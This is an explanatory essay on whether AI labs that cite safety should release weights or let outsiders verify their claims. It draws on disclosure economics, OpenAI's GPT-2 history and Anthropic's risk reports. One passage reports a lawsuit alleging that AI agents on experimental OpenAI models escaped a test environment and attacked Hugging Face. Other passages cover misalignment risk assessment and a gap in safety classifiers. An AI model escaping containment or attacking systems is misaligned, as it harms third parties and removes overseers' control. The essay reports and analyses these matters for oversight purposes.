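# Should AI labs that claim safety motives open their work or let outsiders verify it?

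## What labs can open up, and how the dispute began

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of them give safety as a reason for doing so. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic (2021), the maker of the Claude models, called itself "an AI safety and research company" when it announced an early funding round. Both firms keep their strongest models private, along with many of their methods and some of their safety evidence. Researchers, rival companies and governments disagree about whether a company that says it has this motive owes the public its models, its research, or at least a way for outsiders to check its claims.

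An AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text or images and produces text, images or computer commands. The output depends on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers inside the function. Developers obtain the weights by training the model rather than writing them by hand. A computer runs the model on examples, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that Muse Spark Open, a current model, has 816 billion.

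Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its guide to open models.

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, safeguard or internal practice keeps a named risk below some level. Meta made such a claim when it released Muse Spark Open, saying that the model had received extra safety training and had met the thresholds of Meta's internal risk framework (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Verifying that claim would mean checking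 it without relying on Meta's word.

### Three separate demands

Calls for labs to "open up" bundle together three demands that a company can meet or refuse separately.

A developer can release its model by publishing the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. It can publish its research through papers, code or blog posts that show other scientists how it built the model and what it learned. It can also let outsiders check its safety measures by giving an independent reviewer enough access to verify its claims, though the reviewer may have to keep most of what they see secret.

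OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 shows that a lab can publish research on a model, and let selected outsiders study it, without releasing it to the public. In February 2019 the company published a technical paper on the model but withheld the weights. OpenAI reported in a six-month follow-up that, by August, four research organisations were analysing the full model, which the public still could not download. Labs can also publish work that isn't tied to a model release. OpenAI's alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, opened a blog with a post called *Hello World*, in which they promised to share sketches and notes that would otherwise have stayed inside the company.

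A developer can also release a model's weights without the research behind them, such as details of the training data. How much the omission matters depends on what an outsider wants to do. CSET notes that training data may help explain a model's outputs, while replicating the model requires nearly all of its components and an account of how the developer made it.

Many safety measures exist outside the model, such as monitoring for misuse of the company's service, security to prevent theft of the weights, and rules for what staff may do with a new system before launch. A downloaded model includes none of these, and a paper can only describe them.

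### From internal use to open source

There are several levels of openness between keeping a model in-house and giving everything away. Amazon's Ergo, a model for software work that the company launched on 1 December 2026, has been at most of these levels.

1. Internal use only. Models start here. Before the launch, Amazon's staff had run Ergo on tasks from the company's own businesses, from retail to chip design, as Amazon (2026) reported. Outsiders learn about a model at this stage only if the developer tells them or somebody leaks it.
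2. Restricted partners. The developer picks who gets in. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, described a limited preview of "Turbo" mode, in which Ergo runs several times faster. This is a mild case, since the restriction falls on speed and not on the model. OpenAI's arrangement with its GPT-2 partners restricted the model itself.
3. Paid access. The model stays on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and customers send it requests over the internet. (Free chatbots work the same way.) Anthropic sells Claude Opus 5.5 like this. The operator can refuse requests, and can also switch the whole thing off: in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks.
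4. Open weights. Anyone can download the model. Amazon sells access to Ergo through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, but customers can also take the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and run them on their own hardware. After that Amazon no longer stands between the user and the model.
5. Open source. The developer adds the code, and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild the model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its OLMo models this way.

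People often say "open source" when they mean open weights, and so do some research papers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies the term to any model whose architecture and weights are public. CSET reserves it for software that meets ten criteria. Meta's Llama 2 did not qualify because its licence departed from those criteria, even though anyone could get the weights. The stricter usage is better here because a model can be free to download and still be impossible to rebuild.

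### How OpenAI became less open

OpenAI began as a non-profit on 11 December 2015, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. In its launch post, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. It went a little further in the mission statement in its 2016 tax filing, which included the aim to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Willison (2026) compares the filings year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. These were mostly promises about research. Neither text committed OpenAI to releasing every model it trained or to letting outsiders check its safety work.

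The founders had already discussed limiting this openness in private. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, the research director Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Greg Brockman, another founder, that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued, to show that he had known and agreed. The main text of that post omits a parenthesis, quoted by UPI (2024), in which Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, because it helped recruitment. The early openness was real, but at least one founder valued it partly for recruitment and expected it to end.

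OpenAI had given the public some warning of this. On an early version of its mission page, it said it would not keep information private "for private benefit" but expected, in the long term, to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI wrote more plainly that it still published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The line about openly sharing plans and capabilities disappeared from its tax filing the same year.

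The first big test was GPT-2, a model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing less and announced that OpenAI would withhold the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. OpenAI released the paper and a much smaller version of the model. The researchers called the decision an experiment, admitted that they were not sure it was right, and acknowledged that other groups had the skill to reproduce the work. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published an essay asking OpenAI to release the model and another, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, supporting OpenAI's decision.

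OpenAI then began a "staged release", publishing a version with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, OpenAI and its partners studied the model's risks. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested GPT-2 with four extremist ideologies and showed that extremists could fine-tune it to write propaganda. A Cornell University survey asked people how credible they found the model's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down 6.72, and OpenAI treated that small difference as a reason to release the full version. It also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. That finding mainly covers the smaller versions, since the public did not yet have the largest. Secrecy also had limits, as by August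 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 on their own.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), now OpenAI's chief executive, called the original fear "a misplaced worry", though one that led the company to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adjust to each. None of his five principles mentions publishing research. They include putting general AI into the hands of as many people as possible, which is close to how Sutskever had defined "Open" ten years earlier.

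Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark were named on the GPT-2 announcement and later helped found Anthropic, so they had already taken part in withholding a model on safety grounds before they started the company. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and his sister Daniela its vice president of safety and policy, and at least nine colleagues joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The Financial Times, as quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, cited two people familiar with the split who attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

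Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024. His lawyers wrote in a complaint quoted by Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had become "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. By the time a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in spring 2026, the argument had shifted from closed source to charity law. The jurors had to consider whether Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust in their dealings with Musk, and whether they had broken it by restructuring OpenAI so that its non-profit board lost sole control of the business. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone, Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI argued that nobody had ever promised to keep it a non-profit, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

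On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Because the claims failed on timing, the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken any promise, including one of openness.

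### Who releases weights in late 2026

When Amazon launched Ergo, it compared the model with a dozen others, which it grouped as open or closed. The open group contained Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai; Large 4, from the French company Mistral; Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the chipmaker Nvidia; and Muse Spark Open, from Meta. The closed models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and included Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

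The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the task. In Amazon's own runs of DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and beat every closed model, including Fable 5.2 (75.2). On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, Kimi scored 35.7 and Fable 70.2.

The American developers Meta, Google and OpenAI all release the weights of some models but usually keep their strongest ones proprietary. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that Meta published that model's weights on 15 October 2026 but is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. The release reversed what Chen called Meta's closed course. Google gives away its lightweight Gemma models and sells access to the stronger Gemini. OpenAI has also released open-weight models, but its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is available only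 as a service. eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models* lists some of OpenAI's open-weight models alongside others from Google, Nvidia, Mistral and the Chinese developers MiniMax, Moonshot and Qwen.

Anthropic releases no weights for any Claude model. It was also the only frontier lab that declined to sign a July 2026 industry letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics he had "never advocated" a ban, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported.

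## Why a safety claim nobody can check says little

A lab that keeps its weights private can still tell the public that it has the risks of its models under control, but a careless lab would say the same. Both gain customers, recruits and goodwill from regulators by saying so, and neither gives up anything. So nearly every lab makes the claim, and an outsider learns almost nothing from it about whether a particular lab is careful.

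Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts a number on "almost nothing". If a lab is either careful or careless, and E is the evidence, then

$$P(\text{careful} \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid \text{careful})\,P(\text{careful})}{P(E \mid \text{careful})\,P(\text{careful}) + P(E \mid \text{careless})\,P(\text{careless})}$$

Suppose that careful labs always claim to be safe and that careless ones do so 95% of the time. Someone who gave a lab a 50% chance of being careful should, after hearing its claim, raise that to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.475), or about 51%. Passing a test can raise it much more if few careless labs would also pass.

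| Evidence | Share of careful labs that produce it | Share of careless labs that produce it | Belief that the lab is careful (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab says it is safe | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| The lab passes a strict test | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| The lab passes a lenient test | 90% | 70% | 56% |

These percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows how often careless labs pass safety tests. The important figure is the ratio between the two middle columns, which is 4.5 for the strict test, about 1.3 for the lenient one and 1.05 for the bare claim. A ratio near 1 leaves people's views roughly unchanged. Someone who thought the lab 90% likely to be careful would still think it about 90% likely after hearing the bare claim, and a sceptic would remain sceptical.

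A strict test also loses most of its value if the lab chooses which results to show. Suppose a lab can take five strict tests, with independent results, and publish a single pass. A careless lab has a 67% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵), while a careful lab is almost certain to get one. Seeing that one pass should raise belief that the lab is careful from 50% to only 60%.

Safety claims are often more specific than "our model is safe". *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, lists claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that a safeguard is adequate, and that the developer tested enough to justify a release. It also notes that outsiders are least able to reproduce the results where the claims matter most.

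### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs nothing to make, binds nobody and can't be checked. Cheap talk can be informative if the two sides want the same thing. For example, two friends deciding where to meet have no reason to lie. A lab and a regulator both want to avoid a disaster, but their interests diverge when caution would reduce the lab's revenue or its lead over rivals.

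A costly signal is an act that is easier for someone who has the quality being signaled than for someone who lacks it. In the standard example, from 1973, Michael Spence treated higher education as a way for talented workers to show employers their talent, as Milgrom (1981) recounts in *Good News and Bad News*. Even a degree that taught nothing would work as a signal if untalented workers found it much harder to get.

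Let B be what a lab gains when outsiders believe that it is careful. An act separates the two kinds of lab if its cost satisfies

$$c_{\text{careful}} < B < c_{\text{careless}}$$

Expense alone doesn't make a safety claim credible. If a long safety report costs every lab the same, and that cost is below B, careless labs will publish one too. Letting a competent outsider test the model comes closer to meeting the condition, because a careless lab is more likely to fail the test and the outsider would see it.

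### When silence counts as bad news

Two economists showed in 1981 that sellers may disclose everything they know even if no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie but may be vague or say nothing. If the seller announces "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. A seller who faces such buyers does best to state the exact number.

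Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal any piece of data about a product but can't falsify it. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman leaves out is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". Applied to AI, this would mean that a lab which publishes no results for some dangerous capability has bad ones, and that labs will publish to avoid the suspicion.

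The theorem needs strong assumptions, and most of them fail for AI labs. One is that third parties can easily check what the seller discloses. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which can be checked, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which can't be, since nobody has defined "best". "Our model is safe" is close to the doctor's claim, while a score on a named test is closer to the diamond's weight, provided that someone else can run the test.

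Milgrom also assumed that the buyer can confirm the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". An outsider can't confirm the same statement from a lab that runs thousands of internal experiments. In another version of his model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, and the salesman picks the most favourable ones.

Disclosure can also cost a firm money. Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the theory in 1983. Zhu's lecture slides on his model, *Verrecchia (1983)*, give the usual interpretation of this cost, which is that the information may help competitors. When a firm withholds information, traders then can't tell whether the news is bad or is fairly good but not worth the cost of revealing. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) notes that the higher the cost, the better the news has to be before a firm discloses it.

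A simplified version shows how wide a range of labs can stay silent. Each lab has a safety score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and outsiders trust a lab according to the score they expect it to have. A lab that discloses loses c points' worth of trust and business. A lab at the threshold t is indifferent between disclosing, which is worth t − c, and staying silent, which is worth t/2, the average score of the labs below it. So t = 2c. If disclosing involves no loss, every lab discloses, as in the apple-box result. If the loss is 10 points, labs scoring below 20 stay silent. If it is 30 points, labs scoring below 60 stay silent, and at 50 points no lab discloses.

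If a frontier lab published a full account of its safety tests, rivals might learn how it trains its models, or attackers might learn how to get round its safeguards. The harm could be serious, so secrecy is weak evidence of carelessness, but careless labs can also use the risk as a respectable excuse. Showing the evidence to a reviewer who keeps it confidential would reduce the risk without giving anything to rivals, and would make the excuse much weaker.

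The theorem also fails if outsiders don't know what the lab knows. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's quality test sometimes gives no clear result, so a seller with a bad result can keep quiet and pass for one with an inconclusive result. A lab can also benefit when outsiders are unsure whether it ran a test. If the public doesn't blame labs for what they don't know, a lab has a reason not to test.

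Real audiences are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player knew a fact and could disclose it to another player or withhold it. The informed players disclosed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones. Many of the uninformed players weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses about the fact. The informed players predicted this credulity accurately on average, and those who expected more of it withheld more.

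### The 2020 proposal for verifiable claims

In April 2020, several dozen researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a catalogue of ways to make developers' claims checkable. The report noted that AI companies had adopted non-binding ethics principles. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a company followed its own principles, and some accused the industry of "ethics washing". The report pointed out that airline passengers trust the technology, laws and institutions surrounding a manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety. Miles Brundage and several of his co-authors, including Jack Clark, worked at OpenAI.

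The report defined verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on whether they are likely to be true. This standard is deliberately loose because few claims about AI can be proved mathematically. The report then sorted the tools for checking claims into three groups.

- Institutional mechanisms shape people's incentives and make their conduct visible. They include audits by third parties, red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), bounties for people who report biases or safety flaws, and the sharing of information about incidents.
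- Software mechanisms concern a particular AI system. Audit trails record important steps in building and using it, interpretability research tries to explain how it works inside, and privacy-preserving machine learning limits how much of people's data a developer can see.
- Hardware mechanisms concern the computers. Secure chips can back up claims about privacy and security, and precise measurement of computing power shows what resources a project used. The report also included computing power for academics, who could then test industry's claims themselves.

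Brundage and colleagues asked developers to run red-teaming exercises and share their methods, pilot bounties, share more about incidents, support interpretability research, and build and use privacy tools. They also wanted at least one lab to estimate in great detail the computing power used for a single project. On audits, they asked only that a coalition set up a task force to research how to conduct and pay for them. In their ten recommendations, they did not ask any lab to submit to an audit or release its weights.

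They expected rival labs to benefit from verification too. A developer that can confirm its competitors follow good practice has less reason to cut corners to keep up. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* credits the paper with starting the field of AI verification, though Amodo, an engineering firm, builds hardware for such checks and so benefits if the field is seen as important.

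The report also warned that verification would not be enough. Some important claims can't be verified, and governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. An auditor can confirm that a lab follows its safety policy even if the policy is bad.

### The suspicion that safety talk is good business

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that the most advanced American models were dangerous and called for regulation and independent testing before release. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President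 Trump's council of science advisers, attributed the calls for a slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected instead that talk of existential risk drew attention away from present dangers such as the use of AI in war.

In reply, a spokesperson for Anthropic said the company had called for regulation for several years, and one for OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models.

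In China the suspicion extends to the US government. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argued that terms such as "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" had become tools of industrial policy that shield chosen American firms and make export controls look respectable. Dong teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing and is hardly a neutral observer of that rivalry, but accepts that the risks are real. Dong argues that when the same words describe a danger and justify shutting out a competitor, the two purposes become hard to tell apart. Dong adds that a sincere safety pledge from China's makers of open models would likewise do little to reassure Washington without outside checks.

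A commercial motive gives careless labs one more reason to make a safety claim, though it doesn't make the claim false. That extra reason pushes the 95% in the Bayes example towards 100% and the claim's value as evidence towards zero. A call for independent testing is somewhat better evidence, since a careless lab has more to lose if testing becomes compulsory. But a lab risks little by making that call while the law looks unlikely to pass, and Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX".

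### What an unchecked claim is still worth

Unverified safety claims are worth something, because careless labs may face consequences later for what they say now. Some critics go too far in treating these claims as worthless.

The oldest reply is that sellers have a reputation to protect. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps sellers honest without a court to enforce their contracts. As Rasmusen (1989) summarises their model in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers who expect to profit from future sales will keep quality high to avoid losing that profit. Roughly, cheating is unprofitable if the immediate gain is smaller than the future profit at stake multiplied by the chance that customers find out.

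An AI lab has enormous future profits at stake, but the chance that its failings will be discovered varies widely. Users notice when a chatbot gives bad answers, but they can't see how a lab guards its weights or supervises experiments on unreleased models, and the people harmed by a failure may not be customers. Reputation is also a poor safeguard against a rare catastrophe, which could follow years of good service.

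Someone also has to check whether companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned companies' pledges to the US government into a list of criteria, such as whether a company publicly reports its safety evaluations. An outsider can check that from public documents, but it is much harder to determine whether the evaluations were any good.

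Legal liability penalizes false statements directly. In the Bayes example, if fear of lawsuits made half of all careless labs keep quiet, the bare claim would raise belief from 50% to 67%, even without a test. Grossman similarly assumed that laws against lying, or a guarantee attached to each statement, keep sellers truthful. He also showed that a warranty against breakdown can serve the same purpose when buyers can't judge quality but can see whether the product fails. A warranty against an AI catastrophe would be worth less, because the damage could exceed what the company could pay.

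American states are testing how far liability reaches. At least eight sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October 2026, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Much of their case concerns harm to children and dangerous medical advice, but they also say OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Such suits can be expensive. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures after nearly every state brought claims over its social media platforms.

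California followed on 16 November with a suit about what happens inside the lab. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored warning signs for weeks and, by its own account, learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. The state also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

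California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, and wants money and a court order to stop the risky testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the suit seemed to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". The state's account is still only alleged.

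Even if California wins, the case shows how much liability depends on somebody finding out. The problem came to light through the victim of an attack, not through OpenAI's alleged assurances. The California Attorney General also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If a state government with legal powers can't get the full record, an ordinary customer has little hope of getting it. Liability may also lead cautious lawyers to steer a company towards vague statements that nobody can check, because it is much easier to sue over a specific promise of constant monitoring than over a statement that the company takes safety seriously.

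Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements. When Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access to selected institutions first and to the wider public only after adding safeguards. Such a delay loses sales in a market where models age quickly. A careful lab should be more willing to accept that loss than a careless one because it values the reduced risk. But labs can have other reasons to wait, such as an unfinished product, and Dong saw the Mythos release as a claim to the moral high ground as well as stewardship. OpenAI's pause in training is even harder to interpret because outsiders can't see a training run stop. One of the claims Amodo hopes to make provable is whether a set of computers is training a new model or only running existing ones.

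Finally, a lab's staff know things that the public doesn't, and some of them speak out. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public post calling for a pause in development. A warning from someone who gives up a job is more credible than a press release. But his call was about the direction of the whole industry, and ABC News reported that the companies treated it as a chance to advertise their own safety work.

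Staff who stay also provide some assurance, since a lab that lies about its practices risks an employee contradicting it. How much assurance depends on how often employees would speak up, which varies with confidentiality agreements, loyalty and legal protection for whistleblowers. In the Bayes example, if employees would publicly contradict half of all false safety claims and no true ones, an uncontradicted claim should raise belief from 50% to 68%. If they would contradict only one in ten false claims, belief should rise to 54%.

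## What labs publish about their own safety, and how far it can be checked

Frontier developers publish hundreds of pages about the safety of their models, and the three main documents build on one another. In a safety framework, a company names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the steps it will take if it finds them. It then reports the test results in a system card. In a risk report, it argues that the danger remaining after all the safeguards is acceptable. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company publishes a system card with each model release and a risk report every three to six months.

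### Frameworks and their thresholds

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Twenty companies have since promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that had been published by then. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of oversight. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to tests that try to draw out everything a model can do, although less thorough testing can make a dangerous model look safe.

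Most of the thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. In the version that METR compared, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, measured against the tools available in 2021. Two honest experts could disagree about whether the same test results showed that a model had crossed either threshold. xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmark scores, which are easier to check but may not correspond closely to real danger.

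Vague wording in a lab's safety framework has already caused one dispute. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said that it had complied, and that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its own framework (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders will struggle to show that a company broke its framework if the company itself finds the wording ambiguous.

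Companies also judge for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold, and all twelve frameworks allow for later changes. OpenAI bases its thresholds on descriptions of possible harm approved by its internal Safety Advisory Group.

### How a risk report makes its case

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, added risk reports to the company's framework. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means, roughly, that something in a model's processing could influence its output in a way that a fully informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable.

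The misalignment section is the most formal. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through its argument claim by claim. It splits the risk into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. Each part is then a product of three factors, so that

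$$\text{risk} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k \, h_k \, u_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, $h_k$ is the harm to expect if it does, and $u_k$ is the fraction of that harm which safeguards fail to prevent. The rest of the section argues that the terms are small.

thezvi accepts the equation as a matter of accounting but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities in it. Anthropic mostly gives them in words such as "unlikely" and "low". An outsider can follow the logic but can't check much of the evidence, which includes Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its knowledge of how it trained the current ones. thezvi found the claims about training especially hard to evaluate from outside.

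The final rating doesn't follow directly from the argument either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. But the company wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. That choice is cautious, but it means that a reader who accepted every claim in the section still couldn't have predicted the rating.

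Some evidence is missing from the public versions of safety reports. In an April 2026 risk update on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said it had removed text that could help people misuse AI or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Anthropic itself decides what to remove, though it asks internal and external reviewers to comment on the redactions.

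Outside reviewers see more than the public but may still depend on the company's account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find a bad inference much more easily than a false or missing fact.

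A lab can also revise its report after the review. METR (2026) published two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, one of the version it had received and one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions.

### The February verdict on biological weapons

The biological-weapons rating in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a mistake can get through every stage of the process. Anthropic rated the risk "very low". In August it raised its rating of the February risk to "low", after finding that an important safeguard had been missing from part of its operations for eleven months.

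The first step is to set a threshold, such as whether a model can "significantly" help people make weapons, and the next is to test the model against it. METR lists some of the tests Anthropic ran on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet: trials of how much the model helped novices, a test of whether it could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and questions from LAB-Bench, an open-source benchmark. An outsider could rerun LAB-Bench, but would have to trust Anthropic's account of who took part in the novice trials, what the tasks were and how staff scored them.

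Readers of a system card must also trust the developer's choice of what to include. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examined eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Samadi argues that such documents have become the way to hold a model publicly accountable, even when the evidence most important to the release decision stays inside the company.

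Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. A customer whose request triggers a classifier can confirm that it exists, but not that it runs everywhere. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The affected traffic also bypassed the company's review logs, so routine monitoring could not have revealed the gap.

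The February report came out while the gap was open. Anthropic now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A reader in February could have checked every inference and still been misled, because the mistake was an omission.

Anthropic disclosed the problem on 14 August, about four months after it had ended. It used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent through the platforms in those eleven months for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

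An outsider can check the subtraction, but can't check the transcripts or tell how many dangerous conversations Claude Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems remain unknown. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep Anthropic to its mission, can demand an outside review of the risk reports but had not done so for this one.

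SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published an assessment of one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. It put the risk of catastrophe from known types of chemical or biological weapon at "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones at low "but with substantial uncertainty", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Agreement from specialists makes Anthropic's view of the model more credible, but testing what a model can do won't reveal a missing filter on a contractor platform unless the tester can also inspect the company's systems.

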